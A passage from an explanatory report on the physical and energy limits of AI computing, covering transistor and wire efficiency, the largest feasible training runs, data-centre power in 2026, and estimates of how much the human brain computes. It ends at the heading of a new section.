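| Event | Energy in femtojoules |
|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in the time it takes to switch | 0.001 |
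| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One operation on 16-bit numbers | 150 |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes over 500 times as much energy as an operation on it. Dally's ratio of 64,000 is larger mainly because it compares fetching two 32-bit numbers with just adding them.

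Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but the energy needed to charge a millimetre of wire has hardly changed. That energy depends on the wire's capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt), which has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre for 15 years. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. Wires already accounted for about half of a processor's switching energy in 2004, and Ho and colleagues think their share has grown since.

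Leakage once seemed to be a bigger problem. Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and draws 700 watts. With an older type of transistor, leakage alone would have used about 520 watts. FinFETs, in which the controlling electrode wraps around a raised fin of silicon, cut leakage to about a hundredth of a watt.

### How much better transistors can get

To find the maximum efficiency, Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy E that a conventional chip could spend on one operation with 4-bit numbers:

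E = QN + cLNV²

The first term is for switching transistors and the second for charging wires, with one wire for each switch.

| Quantity | Range for the best possible chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy lost per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules | About 10 to 350 times Landauer's bound, for reliability |
| N, switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at once; control circuits add more |
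| c, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | Up to ten times better than today |
| L, wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today |

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated E for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so anything from about 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 is quite plausible. Even at the mean, each 4-bit operation would use as much energy as Landauer's bound requires to erase 74,000 bits. Conventional transistors would therefore stop improving with most of the 6.5 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate still unused.

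The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers. To compare this with their estimated limit for 4-bit numbers, Ho and colleagues assumed that 4-bit multiplication takes a sixteenth of the energy of 16-bit multiplication, because the standard circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. On that assumption, energy efficiency could improve 207-fold, or between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold within one standard deviation.

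Real chips gain less than this from shorter numbers. Nvidia's later B200 performs only four times as many operations per joule with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. In 4-bit operations, it is about 520 times less efficient than the estimated maximum.

The estimate is optimistic because it counts only short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit. A chip that often fetched numbers from memory would fall far short of it. But the estimate also leaves out technologies that might do better, including reversible circuits, optical links, carbon nanotubes and memory that does arithmetic where the data is stored.

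Energy efficiency is rising slowly. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, GPU operations per joule doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years before 2023. Nvidia's B200, announced two years after the H100, performs about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule, which implies a doubling time of about three years. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take until the early 2040s.

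### The largest possible training run

Delay limits training much more than it limits the use of a finished model, because requests from different users can be processed independently. In training, a program gives the model a batch of text, measures the errors in its predictions and adjusts its parameters slightly. Each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so the updates must happen in order. Within an update, the data must pass through the model's layers one at a time, and the corrections then pass through them in reverse order. Extra chips can share the work within a layer, but they can't start on a layer until the previous one has finished with the same data.

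Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the largest training run this allows. Each layer needs two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so each update to a model with L layers needs 4L in sequence. If each takes at least τ, an update takes at least 4Lτ. In their example, the model has 100 layers and τ is 9 microseconds, which covers starting a calculation on a chip and sending the result to other chips. An update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so a three-month run has time for at most about 2.2 billion updates.

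If every update uses a batch of b tokens (words or pieces of words), a run of length t can use at most bt/(4Lτ) tokens. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model has

P = bt/(80Lτ)

parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which makes the total 6 × P × 20P, or 120P². With batches of four million tokens, the largest model has about 430 trillion parameters and its training takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Because the total depends on the square of bt/(Lτ), small errors in these quantities matter a great deal, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

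Larger batches would raise the limit, but only while the extra examples still improve the update. More examples give a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but once the estimate is good enough, adding more hardly helps.

Chips start to waste time waiting for data well before a run reaches the absolute limit. When more chips share the work, each gets a smaller piece, and smaller pieces need more data per operation. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and involves three million numbers. Multiplying two 10 by 10 matrices takes a thousand multiplications and involves 300 numbers, which is a hundred times as much data per multiplication. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs matrices about 900 numbers wide for its own memory to supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the links between chips are slower than that memory.

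The table gives the size at which a three-month run falls below 80% of the speed a single H100 can sustain, according to their simulations.

| Conditions | Training compute |
|---|---|
| H100s with ordinary networks | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| The fastest links, normally used within a server, joining all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
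| Ordinary networks, but much larger useful batches | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The last row depends on how quickly the largest useful batch grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume that it grows as the sixth root, but researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth close to the cube root. If DeepSeek's result holds for much larger models, the absolute limit could be as high as 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the limit, but there is little research on how much quality they would lose.

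The largest sites are already fairly close to the level in the first row of the table. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would match the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. Running at 40% of peak speed for three months, it could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a fifth of the level at which H100s begin to lose efficiency. Newer equipment should go further before losing efficiency, because Nvidia now joins 72 chips with links that used to join only eight. The absolute limit is about 5,000 times what Colossus 2 could do.

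Electricity supply would limit such a run before delay did. At the H100's efficiency, 2 × 10^31 FLOP in three months would take 1.8 terawatts, about half of the world's average electricity use, even if no time were lost waiting for data. Chips 207 times as efficient would need only about 9 gigawatts, so a very large campus could reach the limit set by delay if transistors came close to their efficiency limit. Cost is an even nearer obstacle, since a run of 10^30 FLOP, one-twentieth the size, would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

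### Power and scale in late 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, about 10% more than Colossus 2, and puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Chips differ in how much they compute per watt, so the site with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. In the same month, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest in computing capacity. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

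According to Epoch AI, the largest single site had computing capacity equivalent to 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Capacity is therefore growing 3.3-fold a year, while chips' energy efficiency is improving only about 1.3-fold. At these rates, the largest site would need about 2.5 times as much power each year, reaching about 16 gigawatts in late 2029 and 100 gigawatts, a fifth of average electricity use in the United States, in late 2031. No single site is likely to get that much, so growth at single sites will probably have to slow within about five years. Developers could still train across several sites, but with longer communication delays.

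Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced projects of over 100 megawatts since early 2021. North America accounted for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers intend to build their own off-grid power supply. Proposals are weaker evidence than construction, but in October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027. It considered the 2027 additions largely secure and those in 2028 less so. It saw growing opposition to data centres in both main US parties and considered a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk.

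SemiAnalysis also thought the shortage could move to chips. Such a shortage may be caused by a lack of memory, because every large AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. Fifty gigawatts would run nearly 30 million B200s in standard servers, with about five billion gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total.

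### Data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator, the FCC, for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) quotes the application's main argument, that the satellites would use "near-constant solar power with little operating or maintenance costs". They would communicate with one another mainly by beams of light, according to an FCC notice (2026). The application also mentions the Kardashev scale, which ranks hypothetical civilisations by how much energy they control.

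The infrastructure company Introl reports that SpaceX projects 100 kilowatts for computing from each tonne of satellite. Launching a million tonnes a year would add 100 gigawatts each year and, at 100 tonnes per launch, take 27 launches a day. The satellites would last about five years, so SpaceX would have to keep replacing them. SoftwareSeni's *SpaceX and the Million-Satellite FCC Filing* describes a satellite, announced separately in March, with 100 kilowatts for AI processors, and Blue Origin's application for a network of 51,600 satellites.

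Like any machine in space, a satellite has to radiate all its heat. A flat panel at 300 kelvin emits at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A 100-kilowatt satellite would need about 110 square metres of radiator at that temperature, or about 60 at 350 kelvin. Its solar panels would need more area, about 290 square metres if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. A real radiator would have to be somewhat larger because the Earth also warms it, but cooling doesn't rule the plan out.

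Weight is a harder problem. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Enough of these servers to draw 100 kilowatts would weigh about 1.3 tonnes, more than SpaceX's target for the whole satellite. Engineers could leave out the fans and much of the casing, but they would have to add solar panels, radiators and engines.

Communication delay between the satellites makes them better suited to running models than to the largest training runs. In the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for one matrix multiplication, light travels 2.7 kilometres. Satellites hundreds of kilometres apart could serve separate users but couldn't divide up a model's layers without slowing training greatly. IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* gives the satellites' purpose as large-scale inference for billions of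 users.

SpaceX expects to dispose of more than 99% of its orbital data centre satellites at the end of their lives, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*. If disposal failed for 1% of a million satellites, 10,000 dead ones would be left in orbit, more than the roughly 9,400 satellites that SpaceX now operates.

### Dettmers and Fu on how much scaling is left

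In December 2025, Dettmers wrote that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before further improvements became physically infeasible. He argues first that smaller transistors improve the efficiency of arithmetic much more than that of moving data, so memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says designers could easily add more arithmetic units, but the memory couldn't supply them with data fast enough.

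Dettmers thinks GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and arithmetic on 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He sees no similar step below 4 bits, only trade-offs between speed and memory. He expects that improvements in how chips work together in racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

He also claims that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially more computation. While GPUs were improving exponentially, he argues, developers could get steady progress for roughly steady increases in spending. If GPUs stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially to sustain that progress.

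Dan Fu replied a week later. He leads work at the cloud company Together AI on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his case. The best training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of this. He also points out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they showed little about what clusters of more than 100,000 new chips could produce. The low utilisation is real, though Together AI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells computing.

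The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026) brought the two together and contrasted Dettmers's concern about moving data with Fu's about wasted performance. In inference, these are largely the same problem. To produce one token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it uses each of them once. An H100 can perform about 300 8-bit multiplications in the time it takes to read one 8-bit parameter, so with a single user it would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. If it serves 300 users at once, it can use each parameter 300 times per reading. Software can group requests this way, but only when enough of them arrive together, and each user's conversation also takes up memory that the others can't share.

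Perfect software could raise utilisation in training from 20% to at most 100%, a fivefold gain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the computation used for the largest training runs grows 4.2-fold a year, so Fu's fivefold gain would equal a little over one year of growth.

Dettmers's two-year deadline runs to the end of 2027, so the events of 2026 can't settle whether he was right, but they make the deadline look too early. The largest sites continued to grow, and most of the construction planned for 2027 seems likely to happen. AI models also kept improving, as Fu expected, although it is hard to tell how much came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. Developers rarely publish their utilisation, so there is less evidence on whether software recovered the wasted performance.

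Dettmers has a stronger case about where growth has to come from. Computing capacity at the largest sites rises 3.3-fold a year but efficiency only 1.3-fold, so most of the increase comes from more chips and more electricity. That can't continue for long, but the power figures suggest problems around 2030 rather than in 2027. His claim that GPUs can no longer improve meaningfully also conflicts with the estimate by Ho and colleagues, unless moving data cancels out most of the 207-fold improvement they expect.

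Dettmers concludes that AGI will not happen, but he doesn't estimate how much computation it needs. Even if scaling stopped in 2027, human-level AI would be out of reach only if it needed more computation than that year's data centres could supply. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, and his doubts about robots rest mainly on the cost of collecting training data rather than on any limit of chips.

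## How much a human brain computes, and how near it is to the limits

The human brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so most estimates of how much computation such intelligence needs start from it. A brain doesn't add and multiply numbers the way a chip does, so we can't count its FLOP/s directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) instead asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform every intellectual task a brain can. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

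An amount of computation that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in town is steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need fewer.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Neurons communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage passes a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to the voltage, a single addition that takes one FLOP.

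The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that a spike reaches each one 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, because a model may have to simulate how the current through the synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A computer would also have to work out when each neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, this takes about 10^13 FLOP/s in a very simple model and 10^17 in one that tracks the ions flowing through the cell's membrane. Carlsmith allots a similar amount of computation to learning, which changes the strengths of synapses, because the usual ways of training artificial networks take only a few times as much computation as running them. Adding firing and learning at most triples the total, which is a small change compared with the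 width of the range.

Many older estimates were higher because they assumed that neurons fire more often. Bostrom's 1998 figure of about 10^17 operations per second assumed 100 spikes per second. Neurons can fire that fast in bursts, but the brain couldn't supply enough energy for all of them to sustain that rate. Lennie (2003), cited by Carlsmith, estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second and found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's method gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second.

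The method depends most on the assumption that a computer can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than they are in these models. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) predicted the output of one detailed model neuron with an artificial network that needed about 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed that much, the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s, but their network may be much larger than the task requires.

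Other evidence suggests that the range is too high. As Good suspected, the brain seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent the same thing. According to one study Carlsmith cites, about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. He finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one.

### Comparing parts of the brain with machines

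The retina detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain, and robots can do this too. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that each of the optic nerve's million fibres carries the results of ten such detections per second. From his experience with robot vision, he estimated that each detection takes about 100 calculations, which gives 10^9 calculations per second for the whole retina.

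Scaling Moravec's figure for the retina up to the whole brain is guesswork. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but perhaps 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. His figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, depending on whether we scale by neurons or synapses.

Newer artificial networks, which predict how retinal cells spike in response to natural scenes, would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to model a whole retina. That implies 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. The retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating motion, but Carlsmith doubts that this explains a difference of four or five orders of magnitude. Reproducing every spike is harder than finding edges, and the researchers weren't trying to make their networks small.

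Image classifiers allow a similar comparison with the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do and uses 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures per second. If the same job occupies a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain would be equivalent to 10^13 FLOP/s, but if it occupies a millionth, the estimate rises to 10^16 FLOP/s. Nobody knows the share, because the visual cortex does much more than name objects. In mice, even its first stage responds to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith takes the comparison only as weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low.

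### The bound from energy

The brain's power supply limits how many bits it can erase. At a power P and temperature T, Landauer's bound allows at most

N = P/(kT ln 2)

erasures per second. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so each erasure takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, and 20 watts allows about 7 × 10^21 per second.

Carlsmith quotes a figure more than twice as high, 1.6 × 10^22, from a 2016 paper by Sandberg. That paper gives the minimum energy as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one.

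Converting erasures into FLOP/s also requires assuming that a computer matching the brain would need no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. If each FLOP corresponds to ten erasures, the limit falls to 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, since a brain might in principle do some of its computing without erasing bits, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound.

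The brain is probably far less energy-efficient than physical limits allow. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, so he expects it to be very far from maximally efficient. By contrast, a paper he co-authored found that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, use only about ten times the energy that Landauer's bound requires.

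| Method | Estimate in FLOP/s | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 | A synapse needs no computation between spikes |
| Retina, from robot vision | 10^12 to 10^15 | The rest of the brain works like the retina |
| Retina, from networks that predict spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | The networks are no larger than necessary |
| Signal traffic | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Brains compute as much per signal sent as computers do |
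| Energy | At most 7 × 10^21 | Each FLOP corresponds to at least one erasure |

The estimate from signal traffic comes from the research group AI Impacts, and Carlsmith didn't check it. Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

### Memory and a lifetime of learning

If the brain stores what it learns in the strengths of its synapses, its memory capacity is the number of synapses times the bits each one holds. Measurements by Bartol and colleagues (2015) suggest at least 4.7 bits per synapse, while other work that Carlsmith cites suggests one bit or even a quarter of a bit. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, these estimates give a total of 3 to 600 terabytes. An Nvidia B200 has about 180 gigabytes of fast memory, so 10 terabytes, near the low end of that range, would fill 56 of them.

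The pattern of connections also holds information. Naming one neuron out of 10^11 takes 37 bits, so a plain list of which neuron each synapse connects to would need at least 460 terabytes. The list would probably take more storage than the synapses' strengths. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program recalculated the anatomy at every step.

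The genome can't contain such a list, because it holds at most about a gigabyte. The rest has to come from general rules of growth and from experience. A brain equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. That is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Carlsmith's full range for the brain gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over the same period.

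The figure of 10^24 leaves out evolution, which went through a great many brains before producing the design each baby inherits. It also counts everything the brain does as learning, including controlling the body. So it is roughly how much computation an efficient learner might need if someone already knew how to build one.

### Copying a brain and matching one

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what this would take at different levels of detail, and Carlsmith reports some of their figures:

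| Smallest things in the model | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Single neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| The cell's chemistry | 10^25 |
| Protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Most people at a workshop on brain emulation expected that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between neurons' spikes and the chemistry inside cells. On hardware as efficient as an Nvidia B200 chip working with 8-bit numbers, simulating the spikes at 10^18 FLOP/s would use about 220 kilowatts, and simulating the chemistry at 10^25 FLOP/s would use more than half the world's average electricity consumption.

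Emulation takes so much computation because the program has to calculate what the parts do, even when it doesn't affect the result. The same is true of emulating a computer chip. Carlsmith imagines someone who doesn't know how Nvidia's V100 works and estimates its computation by counting one FLOP for each of its 20 billion transistors at every clock tick. The estimate comes to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 FLOP/s the chip performs. When programmers simulated the transistors of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, their computer's clock ticked about a million times for every tick of the simulated chip.

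An engineer who understood the 6502 processor could reproduce its arithmetic without simulating its transistors. Nobody understands the brain well enough to do the same, so an emulation has to include details that may be irrelevant. Even then, it may not work. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. But in 2020, Carlsmith found that no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

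The computation needed to simulate a brain is a poor measure of what the brain computes, as the figure for single molecules also shows. If each FLOP erases one bit, 10^43 FLOP/s would take at least 3 × 10^22 watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output. A brain runs on 20 watts because its molecules move without anything having to calculate their motion.

### Brain and chip compared

Dividing the estimates for the brain by 20 watts gives its FLOP per joule:

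| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, if worth 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 |
| Brain, if worth 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 |
| Brain, if worth 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit numbers | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit numbers | 9 × 10^12 |
| Best possible conventional chip, 4-bit numbers (Ho and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Landauer's bound at body temperature, 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.4 × 10^19 |

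On the middle estimate, the brain is about 11 times as efficient as a B200 working with 8-bit numbers. But the estimates range from about a ninth as efficient to 1,100 times as efficient, so the brain may not be ahead. This comparison also assumes the chip runs at its peak. If the chip uses only a tenth of its capacity, as often happens when it runs a trained model, the middle estimate rises to about 100 times.

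The brain's middle estimate is roughly 100 times below the best conventional chip and 700,000 times below Landauer's bound. A long-running argument about AI depends on which of these gaps matters.

### Cannell's argument that little room remains

Jacob Cannell, an engineer, argues in the blog post *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the limits for any computer of its kind. If so, he reasons, hardware that matches the brain will have little room left to improve, and AI can't quickly pull far ahead. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than a practical machine could be, hardware could still improve a millionfold after matching it, and an intelligence explosion might compress that progress into a short time.

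Cannell's main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that self-improving AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky says the brain is half a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows, partly because neurons must pump thousands of ions through each stretch of fibre after a spike. Cannell answers him in a follow-up post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap far beyond human ability).

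Cannell assumes that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts. That is 10^-13 joules per operation, or about 600,000 electronvolts. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 37 times kT at body temperature. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave less than one electronvolt per operation, which Cannell says is about what a conventional computer needs to handle a single bit quickly and reliably.

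He then estimates the least energy a synapse could use. He treats the synapse as multiplying 8-bit numbers with a varying electrical signal, which needs about 100,000 charged particles to be precise enough and so uses around 6,000 electronvolts. For wires, he assumes that each nanometre uses about as much energy as one bit does. This gives roughly a watt for the whole brain, or 60,000 electronvolts per operation. By this estimate, the brain uses only about ten times the minimum energy, or a hundred times if wires are left out.

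### Replies on bits, synapses and wires

In the blog post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil replied that Cannell confuses the energy that holds a bit in place with the energy a machine must lose when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil argued that only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the memory is. Cannell responded that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that is infinitely slow or fails half the time.

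The experiments on erasure support DaemonicSigil, because Jun and colleagues erased a bit using close to kT ln 2 of energy, even with an energy barrier many times higher. An erasure that fails half the time needs no energy. Cannell is right that going faster takes extra energy, but a small molecule in water diffuses across a nanometre in about a nanosecond. The brain takes about a millisecond per step, so the extra energy could be tiny.

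Cannell's estimate of the minimum energy for synapses depends heavily on his assumption of 8-bit precision. Random noise grows as the square root of the number of particles, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as many particles. At five bits, close to what Bartol and colleagues measured, the minimum energy falls from 6,000 electronvolts to about 100. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses dominate the average, which is possible but hard to check.

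DaemonicSigil also points out that a multiplier needn't use a varying signal, and that the minimum energy to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts. That figure includes only the energy to erase the two numbers. If every gate in a standard multiplier loses 46 kT, the total is around 500 electronvolts, not counting losses in the wires. So Cannell's figure of 6,000 electronvolts is too high for a lower limit, though not absurd for a real device.

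The estimate for wires is the weakest step. Physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance for nothing. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* adds that an ordinary network cable carries 10 billion bits per second over 100 metres using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That comes to a few femtojoules per bit per millimetre, compared with about 100 in Cannell's model for reliable signals. (A network cable is far thicker than any wire on a chip, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

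Cannell defends his model on the grounds that it correctly predicts how much energy wires on real chips use, which it does at one volt. But the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at a tenth of a volt the same wire would use about 1 femtojoule per millimetre, while his model gives 10. The agreement at one volt is therefore evidence about present engineering and doesn't establish a physical limit.

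### Reversible computers and cooling

Cannell accepts that a reversible computer could be far more efficient than the brain, and limits his claims about the brain's efficiency to comparisons with conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit they handle. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* lists his reasons for expecting little from reversible computers: they have to avoid erasing intermediate results, they accumulate errors, and they are very sensitive to noise.

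Cannell told DaemonicSigil that reversible computing was little more than one researcher, Michael Frank, and some students. Frank now works at Vaire, whose first reversible chip saves only a modest amount of energy. So for the next few years, Cannell is probably right to leave reversible computers out. But the limit he describes is technological, and DaemonicSigil objected that calling it "the thermodynamic limit" makes it sound much firmer than it is. Cannell agreed that he should say "conventional" more often.

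With that restriction, his conclusion looks reasonable. The limit Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips is about a hundred times the brain's energy efficiency, using the middle estimate of how much the brain computes. The advantage would be smaller if fetching data from memory takes much of the energy.

Cannell also argues that a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. His formula is for an object that cools only by radiating heat. Blood cools brains, and air or water cools chips, so his formula is little help in working out how small either could be. Cannell answers that a coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat, which is true but sets a much looser limit on size.

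### More power and more speed

Even if no machine could beat the brain's efficiency, a machine could still use more energy than a brain does. Food supply limited how much energy our ancestors' brains could use, and the width of the birth canal limited brain size, but neither limit applies to a data centre. A commenter compares this to flight, where birds may go further per calorie than aircraft, but aircraft are faster and jet fuel is cheap.

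Cannell estimates that GPUs could run brain-sized networks on about a kilowatt each, a hundred times the power a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each network would cost under $900 a year, much less than most salaries.

Cannell has a better argument about speed. A network with as many connections as a brain needs many GPUs just to hold it. He argues that those GPUs could run many copies at the speed of a brain but couldn't run one copy much faster, because they spend their time fetching connection strengths from memory. A B200 GPU can read its entire memory about 44 times per second, so the 56 needed to hold a 10-terabyte network could update it only about 44 times per second.

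The network can be read faster, however, if it is spread over more chips. If 5,600 B200s shared it, each would hold a hundredth as much and could read its part 4,400 times per second. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and usually far less often. Communication between chips would eventually limit the speedup, but an exchange takes 9 microseconds, which is short enough to allow 4,400 reads per second.

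Cannell's own figures also imply that a machine with the brain's design, in which each artificial synapse both stores data and computes, could run much faster than the brain. He says speeding it up a thousandfold would raise its power from 10 watts to about 10 kilowatts and make it about as hot for its size as a current GPU. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws about that much power. In a later comment, Cannell wrote that the largest effect of digital minds would probably be "just raw speed".

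He also argued that an AI couldn't quickly get enough chips. When GPT-4 was among the largest models, he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10^26 FLOP per day. He estimated that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, and he expected each further step to take about ten times more. A single site, Colossus 2, may now have more computing power than he estimated for the whole world.

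### Software

None of these calculations shows that the brain's algorithms are efficient. A computer can be as efficient as physics allows and still run a wasteful program. Cannell measures how efficiently the brain performs synaptic operations, and a commenter objects that this doesn't establish how many of those operations thinking requires. Brains and artificial networks might both use far more operations than necessary.

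The slowness of neurons may have ruled out some good ways of computing. A commenter gives the example of calculating a sine. A processor with only two clock cycles would have to look up the answer in an enormous table, while one with 200 cycles could calculate it with almost no memory. Neurons can take only a few hundred steps in a second, so evolution could hardly have found a way of seeing or planning that needs thousands of steps in a row.

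Cannell answers that primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains separately, and that AI researchers also arrived at neural networks. He thinks one of these searches would probably have found a far better method if one existed. This is some evidence against an easy improvement, but the searches weren't independent. The animals all had slow neurons and limited food, and they inherited the basic design of their brains from a common ancestor. The researchers borrowed the idea of neural networks from brains.

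Differences between people also suggest that software has room to improve. Some people are much better than others at mathematics or invention, although their brains use about the same power. Cannell attributes such differences to small variations in brain hardware and to different experience. If he is right, experience can still make a large difference without any gain in energy efficiency, and an AI's developers can choose what it learns from. Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

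## Which abilities need how much computation: the evidence from AI

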